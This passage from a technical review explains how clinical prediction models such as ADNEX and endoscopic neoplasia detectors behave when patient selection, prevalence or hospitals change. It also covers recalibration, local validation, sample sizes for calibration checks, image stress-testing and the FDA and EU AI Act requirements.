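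The same women also had more cancers than expected under the O-RADS classification. In its "almost certainly benign" category, 2.8% of masses were malignant, compared with the expected rate of under 1%, though with only four cancers this could be chance. A distorted sample would affect both O-RADS and ADNEX, whereas a fault in ADNEX's formula would not affect O-RADS.

### Why leaving patients out changes the results

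Selection can affect discrimination or calibration separately. For example, suppose 1,000 women each have a mass, and 200 of the masses are malignant. The model's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 within each group, and the mean is 0 for benign masses and 2.2 for malignant ones. The model is perfectly calibrated for these women. Two studies each test it on about 600 of them.

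| Women in the study | Number | Malignant | AUROC | Real risk when the model predicts 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 20% | 0.94 | 10% |
| Only those with a predicted risk of at least 2% | 610 | 32% | 0.90 | 10% |
| All malignant masses and a random half of the benign ones | 600 | 33% | 0.94 | 18% |

In the study with the 2% cut-off, doctors chose patients using only information already in the model. This removed the benign masses that were easiest to recognise, so the remaining women were harder to rank. Calibration did not change, because each woman's predicted risk remained correct after selection. The 390 women left out were even harder to rank, with an AUROC of about 0.74, because their scores fell within a narrow range.

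In the study that left out half of the benign masses, selection depended on the diagnosis, which was not an input to the model. Among women with a predicted risk of 10%, half of those with a benign mass are missing, so the actual odds of cancer are twice the predicted odds. The AUROC stays the same because the remaining benign masses are similar to the missing ones.

Both effects appear in IOTA5. The AUROC was lower in the operated women and in the followed women than in all the women together, as with the 2% cut-off. The predictions were also too high in the followed women, which implies that doctors, who could see the whole scan and ask about symptoms, knew something about these women that the nine predictors left out. Van Calster's group adds that most of the malignant tumours among followed women were borderline tumours, which can look benign on ultrasound.

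### Correcting for prevalence

When two places differ only in how common a disease is, a hospital can correct a model by replacing the prevalence term in its log-odds, the term that separated the two hospitals in the pneumonia study. With π₁ as the old prevalence and π₂ as the new one:

corrected log-odds = model's log-odds + ln(π₂/(1 − π₂)) − ln(π₁/(1 − π₁))

Suppose a model comes from a setting where 30.5% of masses are malignant, as in the Italian study, and is used at a clinic where 10% are, as in the IOTA5 centres without a cancer unit. The log-odds of these prevalences are −0.824 and −2.197, so the correction is their difference, −1.373. If the model gives a woman a risk of 30%, her log-odds are −0.847. Adding the correction gives −2.220, or a risk of 9.8%. This moves her from well above the 10% threshold for referral to an oncology centre to just below it.

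The formula assumes that malignant masses look alike in both places, and that benign masses do too. This assumption holds for the study that left out half of the benign masses at random. A model fitted to that study would give a risk of 18% to a woman whose real risk among all 1,000 women is 10%, and the correction would bring it back to 10%. The assumption fails for the study with the 2% cut-off, where a fitted model would already give the right risk of 10% and the correction would wrongly lower it to 5.5%. The two studies have almost the same prevalence, so a hospital cannot use prevalence alone to decide whether to correct.

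If the assumption held and masses with the same diagnosis looked alike everywhere, a fixed threshold would have the same sensitivity and specificity at every centre. In their meta-analysis of ADNEX, Barreñada and colleagues found that sensitivity at the 10% threshold was higher and specificity lower where more masses were malignant, although the AUROC did not change with prevalence. But ADNEX includes the type of centre as a predictor, which would by itself produce some of this pattern, because the model gives a higher risk to a woman at an oncology centre than to one with the same findings elsewhere.

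Because of this predictor, the ADNEX formula already allows for some of the difference between oncology centres and other hospitals, so applying the whole correction would count that part twice. Much variation remains, however. *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling* (Barreñada, De Cock Campo and colleagues, 2025) divided 2,489 women from 17 hospitals into 14 groups, in which the share of malignant masses ranged from 16% to 72%. The average risk predicted by ADNEX without CA125 ranged only from 10% to 53%, and the model underestimated risk overall.

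Low-prevalence clinics also have to choose a threshold. The Danish study *Evaluation of the IOTA ADNEX Model, Two‐Step Strategy and RMI* followed 966 women, using tissue diagnosis or at least 12 months of follow-up to determine the outcome. For clinics outside the specialist hospital, the researchers favoured a 15% threshold, which referred about 14% of women and caught about 63% of the malignant tumours. Raising the threshold from 10% to 15% has the same effect on referrals as subtracting 0.46 from every woman's log-odds, which is a third of the correction in the worked example.

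The British paper *Diagnostic tests for ovarian cancer in premenopausal women with non-specific symptoms (ROCkeTS)* instead recommends a risk threshold of 10% for women before menopause, partly because 60% of the ovarian cancers in the study were at stage 1 or 2 and likely to be curable. However, this threshold leads to more false alarms in clinics than in surgical studies. At the NHS clinics in *Mixed-methods evaluation of the implementation of IOTA-ADNEX ultrasound triage*, 12 of the 45 women with a risk of 10% or more (27%) had a borderline or malignant tumour, with a few results still pending. In the Nanjing surgical data, 98 of 155 did (63%).

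### Correcting with a small sample of known outcomes

A hospital can avoid the assumption if it knows the outcomes of some of its patients. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses such patients to adjust the calibration intercept, the method that corrected the prostate calculators. If the model comes from the study with the 2% cut-off, the constant to add is 0, because the average prediction already matches the prevalence among all 1,000 women. If it comes from the study with half of the benign masses, the constant is −0.69. Both constants are correct, but the method still assumes that one constant suits every patient.

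Li's group then tested software that acts on the corrected risks. They trained models on one public collection of lung cancer patients to predict death within two years, and applied them to 123 patients from another collection, 28 of whom had died. The software used conformal prediction, a method that lists the outcomes it cannot rule out for each patient and sets its threshold so that the list includes the true outcome for about 90% of all patients. It cleared patients without human review only when survival was the sole outcome on their list, and sent the rest to a doctor.

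Before the correction, the model based on clinical data referred every patient to a doctor. Afterwards it referred 42.5%, but it also cleared 39% of the patients who died within two years. The share of patients whose list of possible outcomes included the true one hardly changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%. Because 22.8% of patients died, the method can be wrong about as many as 44% of the deaths and still meet its 90% target, provided that it is nearly always right about the survivors.

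Setting a separate threshold for patients who died reduced the share wrongly cleared to 1.7%, but 95.6% of patients then needed review. This method needs at least nine deaths to set its threshold, and the 31 patients set aside for this included an average of seven. The results come from repeated random splits of the same 123 patients, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. The correction made almost no difference to a second model, which used image measurements.

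The 123 patients are themselves a selected group, because the researchers excluded anyone lost to follow-up before two years but kept everyone known to have died by then. This raises the apparent death rate, and a constant fitted to these patients would include that error.

### Early cancer in one image out of a hundred

In Barrett's oesophagus, long-term acid reflux changes the lining of the lower oesophagus and raises the risk of cancer. Patients have regular endoscopies to look for neoplasia, meaning early cancer or the abnormal tissue that precedes it. Well under 1% of patients develop cancer in a year, so nearly every image shows no neoplasia. Developers usually train and test models that detect neoplasia on image collections with far more of it than a clinic would see.

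RARE25, an international competition, measured how the selection of patients affects a detector's apparent value. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 11 teams from seven countries. The organisers released 3,095 training images from two Dutch centres, 158 of them with neoplasia (5%). They withheld a test set from 12 centres, with 23,176 images without neoplasia and 3,232 with it (12%).

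To imitate routine surveillance, the organisers kept all the negative test images and randomly drew one image with neoplasia for every 100 without. They repeated the draw 1,000 times. The main measure was the share of flagged images that showed neoplasia when the threshold was set to catch 90% of cases.

The winning team, from the German Cancer Research Center, had an AUROC of 0.920 on the full test set, where 32.0% of the images it flagged showed neoplasia. With one case of neoplasia per 100 negative images, that share fell to 3.5%, and no team reached 4%.

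Both tests used the same detector. In the test with 3,232 cases, it caught 90% of them and 32.0% of its flags were correct, so it must have flagged about 27% of the negative images. With 232 cases and the same number of false alarms, only 3.3% of flags would be correct, close to the reported 3.5%, and AUROC does not reflect this drop.

The teams had better results in their own tests. One Korean team reported that 25% of the images its detector flagged showed neoplasia in cross-validation, which trains on part of the training images and tests on the rest. Neoplasia was present in 5% of those training images. With one case per 100 negatives, only about 6% of the same detector's flags would be correct, so prevalence explains most of the gap between 25% and the competition results. The rest may come from the new hospitals, or from the difficulty of measuring performance with so few positive images.

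Recalibration could not have solved the problem, because it leaves the images in the same order and so doesn't change the share of correct flags at 90% sensitivity. The winning team adjusted its final scores for the expected ratio of 1 to 100, the same kind of correction as in the ovarian example, but this only makes the scores more believable as probabilities.

These detectors might be more useful at a lower sensitivity. At the realistic ratio, a University of Tokyo team's detector reached an area under the precision-recall curve, an average over all thresholds, of 0.53. Its flags on the highest-scoring images must therefore have been correct far more often than 3.5% of the time, and most false alarms came from trying to catch the subtlest lesions, which are also the ones an endoscopist is most likely to miss.

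The competition also simplifies clinical practice by using images from only one model of endoscope. The organisers resampled images rather than patients, but an endoscopist sees many views of the same tissue in each patient, so the number of false alarms per examination is unknown.

### Giving more weight to patients like the new ones

Developers can also allow for a different mix of patients while they build a model. Suppose a hospital has many older records and a few recent ones that better represent its future patients. A model built from all the records will mainly fit the old mix, but the recent records alone may include too few patients. *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses all the records but gives less weight to old patients who are unlike the new ones.

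Their method first fits a logistic regression that predicts, from the predictors x, whether a patient belongs to the old group or the new one. With s old patients and n new ones, the weight of an old patient is

w = P(new | x) / P(old | x) × s/n, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose there are 90,000 old patients and 10,000 new ones, and the regression gives one old patient a 5% probability of belonging to the new group. That patient's weight is 0.05/0.95 × 9, or 0.47, because patients like this one are about half as common in the new group as in the old. New patients all have a weight of 1. The risk model is then fitted to everyone, with each patient's contribution multiplied by their weight.

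The method assumes that patients with the same predictors have the same risk in both groups. If that holds, a model of the right form trained on unlimited data would not need the weights, because it would learn the same relationship from the old patients. The weights help because real models simplify that relationship, and weighting makes the model most accurate for the kinds of patients it will be used on.

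Elayan and colleagues tested this on 166,394 Swedish heart attack patients, 351 of whom had a cardiac arrest outside hospital within 90 days of discharge. To make the two groups differ, they drew the old group from patients aged 18 to 80 and the new group from those aged 57 to 103. With 20,000 new patients, fewer than the 33,123 they had calculated a model would need, the weighted model had a calibration slope of 0.98, closer to 1 than the alternatives. With 73,660 new patients, a model built on the new group alone had a slightly better slope (0.95 against 0.92), but the data contain so few cardiac arrests that this difference means little.

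When the age ranges did not overlap, the weights of the old patients fell to almost zero. The method then gave the same result as using only the new patients, a slope of 0.77 with 20,000 new patients. Elayan's group still recommends always using the weights, since they did no harm when there was no shift.

Weighting could help less with a model like ADNEX. A surgical dataset contains few women with clearly benign masses, and those women usually had some other reason for surgery, such as pain. Weighting cannot add data on the women who did not have surgery. It also cannot correct for doctors' use of information outside the predictors when choosing who has surgery, because women with the same predictors then have different risks depending on whether they had surgery.

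### Choosing a published model that suits the hospital

A hospital without the data to build a model can still choose among published ones. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how to make that choice in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, using data on patients from six hospitals who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. The models predicted whether the cancer would return within five years.

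The hospitals had operated on very different patients. Among those who had surgery without chemotherapy, the average number of liver tumours was 1.1 in Graz, Austria, and 5.1 in Yokohama, Japan. The share alive without recurrence after five years ranged from 22% at Johns Hopkins in the US to 62% in Graz.

The researchers trained models at each hospital and tested them at the others. For the Johns Hopkins models, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama, where about 25% of patients were free of recurrence, but nearly 0.35 in Graz. If the developers had tested them only in Rotterdam and Yokohama, they would have concluded that the models worked well at other hospitals.

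Bertsimas and colleagues suggest choosing the model whose original patients had the five-year recurrence rate closest to the hospital's own. For each of the five patient groups treated with surgery alone, this rule picked the model with the smallest or second-smallest calibration gap. The difference in recurrence rates correlated with the calibration gap at 0.80 for surgery alone and 0.74 for surgery with added chemotherapy.

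Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because the average gap cannot be smaller than the difference between the average prediction and the observed rate. If the Johns Hopkins models had predicted the same average risk in Graz as at Johns Hopkins, the gap would have been at least 0.40. The actual gap was almost 0.40, so the models' predictors, which include the number and size of the tumours, accounted for little of the difference between the hospitals.

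A hospital must know its own five-year recurrence rate to use the method. With that rate, it could instead shift the predictions of any of the models until their average matched, as Li's group did, and then choose the model that ranks patients best. Bertsimas's group did not compare the two approaches. They prefer to choose a model without recalibrating it because recalibration usually needs data from the patients on whom the model will be judged, but their own method also uses those patients' average outcome.

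They also offer developers a version of weighting for when the future hospital is unknown. It divides the training patients into eight groups by predicted risk, then weights the groups to match the spread of recurrence risk in a published meta-analysis. This improved average calibration at outside hospitals for three of the five patient groups treated with surgery alone and four of the five given chemotherapy, but hardly changed how patients were ranked. The gains were largest for hospitals whose models had transferred worst to other hospitals.

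A well-calibrated model was not always useful. The Graz model was well calibrated for Cleveland Clinic patients treated with surgery alone, 54% of whom were free of recurrence. But it gave nearly all of them a risk between 20% and 45%, and over most thresholds, using it to decide on chemotherapy was little better than treating everyone. A hospital that chose a model only by matching recurrence rates would have chosen this one.

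## Local testing before a hospital switches a model on

After choosing a model, a hospital still has to find out how it performs on the hospital's own patients. Often the only evidence is an external validation done elsewhere. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that such a study should no longer serve as the final test, and that every hospital should test a model on its own data before using it and repeat the test for as long as the model is in use.

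### The proposal

They argue that researchers often pick an external dataset because it is available, whether or not its patients resemble those on whom hospitals will use the model. Vendors then sell the same model to hospitals in many countries, and a few datasets cannot represent them all.

The problem is worse for models that use operational inputs, which reflect how a hospital delivers care rather than the patient's biology. Youssef and colleagues would be suspicious of a readmission model that worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because patients, treatment and record-keeping differ so much between those cities. They add that a model's usefulness depends on what local staff do with its output, which can't be learned from an outside dataset.

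Under the proposal, a hospital first runs the model on its historical records. It then runs the model on live patients without acting on the output, compares the predictions with the patients' actual outcomes, and fine-tunes the model on the data from this silent phase. A hospital with no usable records starts with the silent phase. After the model goes into use, the hospital keeps measuring its performance and updates the model as needed. Software teams already maintain models this way, a practice called machine learning operations (MLOps).

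The letter has no data of its own and sets no testing interval, sample size or pass mark. The longer preprint, *All models are local* (2023), claims that small local samples are useful for fine-tuning and cites one study, in which researchers adapted a general deterioration model to Covid-19 using data from the first weeks of the pandemic. The sepsis experiments in intensive care also support this claim, since retraining worked better than using an imported network unchanged, even where local data were scarcest.

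### Objections

External validation can reveal faults that raise a model's score in local testing. For example, a pneumonia network that recognises the ward's X-ray machine would pass a test at its own hospital.

One good external study can also spare many hospitals from each having to test the same model. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a guide for researchers, gives the example of the Framingham score for heart disease, which the UK's health guidance body recommended at the time. An independent test found that the score was systematically miscalibrated and had no net benefit at the treatment thresholds then in use.

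The two sides disagree less than the letter's title suggests. The same guide accepts that a model may not need immediate external validation if its developers used a large dataset that represents the target patients. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, a 2026 review, recommends mainly local tests for a model that one hospital builds for itself, and external validation as well for a model that must work elsewhere. This advice is more convincing than the preprint's suggestion that external validation may not be necessary at all. A hospital buying a model can use external studies to draw up a shortlist and local tests to make the decision.

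Small hospitals lack the cases and staff for local testing. In the preprint, Youssef and colleagues consider whether a hospital with no data could rely on a validation in a similar population. They object that there is no validated measure of similarity, and that hospitals with similar patients may still differ in equipment and workflow. These objections explain why local data matter but don't help a hospital that sees ten cases a year. Staff time can be short even where data exist, as it was at the Scottish breast screening service that could not recalibrate its software before a study.

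Local outcomes may also be poorly recorded. The silent phase compares predictions with the "clinical ground truth", but the result can depend heavily on how the outcome is defined, as it did for Epic's sepsis model. A hospital that takes its outcomes from billing codes would tune the model to its coding habits. The hospital should first have clinicians review a sample of records to see how often the recorded outcome is right.

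### A workable sequence

The easiest checks need no outcome data, so a hospital can do them first. Staff list each predictor with its unit, laboratory test, device, software version and definition, and compare this with the developers' list. The comparison can reveal a different scale for band neutrophils, a different method of measuring prostate volume or a mammography machine that the developers rarely used. It can also reveal a predictor that is not available when the model runs, such as a diagnosis code that staff assign after discharge.

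The hospital then compares its recent inputs with the training data, for which the vendor has to supply at least each predictor's average, spread and share of missing values. Guan and colleagues distinguish shifts in a whole distribution from anomalies, which are single inputs far outside anything in the training data. Cohen's d shows which differences in averages are large, but it can miss rare errors. For example, a laboratory system might write 0 for a missing potassium result in one patient in 200. If the true average is 4.0 mmol/L with a standard deviation of 0.5, the recorded average falls only to 3.98 and Cohen's d is about 0.04, yet the model receives an impossible value for that patient. Checking for values outside the plausible range would catch this error.

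Running the model on past records gives the first figures for local performance, because the outcomes are already known. But past records include late results and corrections that have not yet reached live records. Silent running, in which the model processes live data but staff don't see its output, tests the data feed as well as the predictions and shows how many alerts staff would receive each day. In the London breast clinics, it showed within about two weeks that thresholds from older mammograms were far too low. It cannot show how doctors respond to the output, so the hospital still needs a supervised start with real users.

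Once outcomes are known, the hospital checks the O:E ratio, the calibration slope, and the sensitivity and number of false alarms at the operating point. If the ranking is good but the average risk is wrong, adding a constant to the log-odds is enough. If the slope is wrong too, the hospital needs to rescale the log-odds, and if the ranking is poor, it needs to retrain the model or choose another.

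The adjusted model needs a new test on patients whose data were not used to adjust it. Fitting a new intercept makes the average prediction match the observed rate in the sample used, so retesting on the same patients would give an O:E ratio of 1 even if that sample was unusual.

Guan and colleagues describe a rule for repeat tests that raises an alert when a performance measure falls below its value at validation by more than a set tolerance. They also cite a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland, in which models predicting death in hospital could remain effective for more than a year and then gradually declined. A yearly check might have been enough there, but a new scanner can change the scores immediately. Hospitals should therefore also repeat the test after any known change in equipment, software or guidelines, and an alarm on the model's outputs can prompt another test.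 Repeat tests are harder to interpret than the original because doctors are by then acting on the model's warnings.

### How many outcomes a calibration check needs

The usual advice is to test a model on at least 100 patients who had the event, and ideally 200 or more. It comes from studies such as *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015). Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) tested this advice by simulation in *External validation of clinical prediction models*. One example was a model for deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot in a deep vein), which about 22% of the patients had. They assumed the model was perfectly calibrated and measured how wide the 95% confidence intervals would be.

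| Measure | Width with 100 events (461 patients) | Width with 200 events (922 patients) | Events needed for a precise estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.09 | 0.06 | 85 (width 0.1) |
| O:E ratio | 0.35 | 0.25 | 302 (width about 0.2) |
| Calibration slope | 0.46 | 0.33 | 531 (width 0.2) |

In this example, 100 events are enough to check how well the model ranks patients. But with only 100 events, a perfectly calibrated model could easily show a calibration slope of 0.8 or 1.2, and the hospital would not know whether to correct it. Reaching 531 events takes 2,430 patients. The slope is even harder to estimate if patients have similar risks. When Snell and colleagues made the predicted risks very similar, the slope's confidence interval was more than 1 wide even with about 500 events.

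In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) calculated the sample needed to test a model of deterioration in Covid-19 patients, 43% of whom deteriorated. Estimating the calibration slope to within 0.15 either way required 949 patients, including 408 events. In simulations of that size, the observed risk at a given predicted risk varied by 5 to 15 percentage points over most of the range, even though the model was perfectly calibrated. With 100 events it varied by 20 to 25 points. With 918 events it still varied by 5 to 10 points, and they doubted that the improvement over 408 events would justify the cost.

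A hospital can estimate what it needs for the O:E ratio by hand:

events needed = (1.96/m)² × (1 − prevalence)

Here m is the acceptable error on the natural logarithm of the ratio, so 0.1 means about 10% either way. With a prevalence of 22%, the formula gives 384 × 0.78, or 300 events, close to the 302 from the simulations. When the outcome is rare, it gives nearly 384. The smaller London breast screening service, which found about three cancers a week, would take about two and a half years to record that many events. A single hospital with about 55 deaths a year on its general wards, as in Toronto, would take nearly seven.

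A hospital can detect a large error with far fewer events. The Salzburg study of prostate calculators had only 34 cancers among 97 men. Alberts's calculator had an O:E ratio of 1.94, and the same formula gives an interval of roughly 1.5 to 2.5, which rules out good calibration. A small hospital can therefore use a few dozen events to reject a badly calibrated model, but not to confirm that a model is well calibrated.

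An adjustment based on few events is also imprecise. With 50 events in the thrombosis example, the constant the hospital adds to the log-odds would be uncertain by about 0.36 either way, so a patient with a corrected risk of 10% might have a true risk anywhere from 7% to 14%. Hospitals with the same equipment and similar patients could pool their outcomes, though opposite errors at different hospitals can cancel out in the pooled result and go unnoticed.

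The shortage of cases also weakens the evidence from external validations. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* cites a review of 78 validation studies published in 2010, of which 46% had fewer than 100 events and 68% did not report evaluating calibration.

### Stress tests with altered images

A developer or hospital can also look for weaknesses before any local outcomes exist by altering the inputs and seeing how the predictions change. For a formula, this takes minutes. For example, a urologist can lower every PSA value by 20.7%, the difference between two laboratory tests, and count how many men cross the biopsy threshold. Images can change in many more ways, and choosing realistic changes takes expertise.

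Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, built ModelAuditor, a program that chooses how to test an image classifier for a particular setting. A large language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asks the user what the classifier is for and where it will be used. Two copies of the language model then debate which performance measures and which of 22 image alterations suit that setting. The alterations include changes in brightness, contrast and colour, blur, noise, rotation, zoom and file compression. The program applies the chosen alterations to a sample of labelled images, measures how much performance drops and writes a report with suggestions for retraining. An audit takes 5 to 10 minutes on a laptop and costs less than half a dollar.

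Kuhn and Buettner audited a prize-winning melanoma classifier for a setting they described as rural clinics that send in smartphone photographs. Modest changes in brightness lowered its sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. The classifier therefore missed 53% of melanomas, up from 41% on unaltered images, but the report said it missed every third one. A doctor who read only the summary would have underestimated how many melanomas the classifier missed.

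They then trained four network designs on each of three tasks and tested them on images from somewhere else. They compared training without altered images, training with AutoAugment (a standard set of alterations developed for ordinary photographs) and training with the alterations ModelAuditor suggested. The table gives averages over the four designs.

| Task and measure | No alterations | AutoAugment | ModelAuditor |
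|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in lymph node tissue, new hospital (balanced accuracy, %) | 86.1 | 92.0 | 93.7 |
| Chest X-ray findings, new collection (AUROC × 100) | 74.2 | 77.3 | 77.6 |
| Skin lesions, Australian clinic (AUROC × 100) | 78.5 | 73.0 | 80.9 |

ModelAuditor's suggestions clearly helped compared with no alterations, which is a weak baseline. They were hardly better than AutoAugment on chest X-rays, and their advantage over it was largest on skin lesions, where AutoAugment made three of the four networks worse. The abstract reports that the suggestions recovered 15 to 25% of the lost performance, but the detailed figures for tissue imply about 60%.

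A network could pass the audit and still be less accurate at a new hospital. Kuhn and Buettner used a fresh copy of ModelAuditor to examine one of the retrained tissue networks, a vision transformer. The audit predicted that the network would perform consistently across scanning equipment and preparation methods. Balanced accuracy for that design was 98.1% on images from a familiar source but 88.4% at the new hospital. The network had trained on the same kinds of alteration that the audit applied, so it was likely to pass whether or not real hospitals differ in those ways.

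Kuhn and Buettner acknowledge that simulated changes cannot cover everything and that hospitals still need to monitor models in use. Their program handles only images, and it cannot simulate changes in how common the disease is or how doctors define it. A hospital can use a stress test to decide what to watch for during the silent run, but not as a replacement for the silent run.

### What regulators require

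In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many of these models as medical devices. It allows local adjustment mainly through predetermined change control plans. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. If the FDA accepts the plan when it reviews the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each.

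A manufacturer of mammography software could list a new recall threshold for each clinic as an intended change in a predetermined change control plan. The plan would specify how many examinations setting the threshold requires and how far the software's recall rate may exceed that of human readers, and it would assess the risk that a higher threshold would cause the software to miss cancers. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a plan can cover adaptation to individual sites, and changes outside it can require a new submission. The plans are optional, and the FDA's 2024 version of the guidance is labeled "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations".

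The FDA has not settled its position on monitoring devices in use. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure real-world performance and detect drift (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). Its broader January 2025 guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life was still a draft when Taylor (2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*) reported that the agency aimed to finalise it in the 2027 fiscal year. In August 2026 the FDA asked for views on monitoring devices that use generative AI. It has also contracted for a system to track AI devices, of which it has authorised more than 1,600 (Yesil, 2026, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*).

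These documents concern manufacturers, and none requires a hospital to test a model on its own patients before using it. Models that hospitals build for themselves fit the regulatory system poorly. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has called on Congress to write separate rules for models developed and used in academic medical centres, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

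European Union law goes further. The Medical Device Regulation, which already applies, requires manufacturers to collect and review data on their devices after sale. The EU AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must certify the device, as is the case for most diagnostic software. Manufacturers will have to manage risks, document their training data, state the system's accuracy and monitor its performance throughout its life. Like the FDA, the EU lets manufacturers have planned changes assessed in advance.

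The AI Act also requires hospitals that use these systems to follow the manufacturer's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the systems, monitor their operation, report serious problems and keep their logs for at least six months. Hospitals that control the input data must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. This last duty is the closest to a local test, and it would cover comparing local inputs with the inputs the model is meant to receive. It does not require a hospital to measure calibration or accuracy against its own patients' outcomes.

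As of December 2026, these duties do not yet bind hospitals. The Act as passed in 2024 applies them to medical devices from 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028.

The Act could also discourage the local fine-tuning that Youssef and colleagues recommend, because a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. Changing a threshold within limits the manufacturer has set would probably not count as a substantial modification, but retraining the network on local patients might. A hospital that wants a retrained model therefore has good reason to ask the manufacturer to include local retraining in its planned changes.
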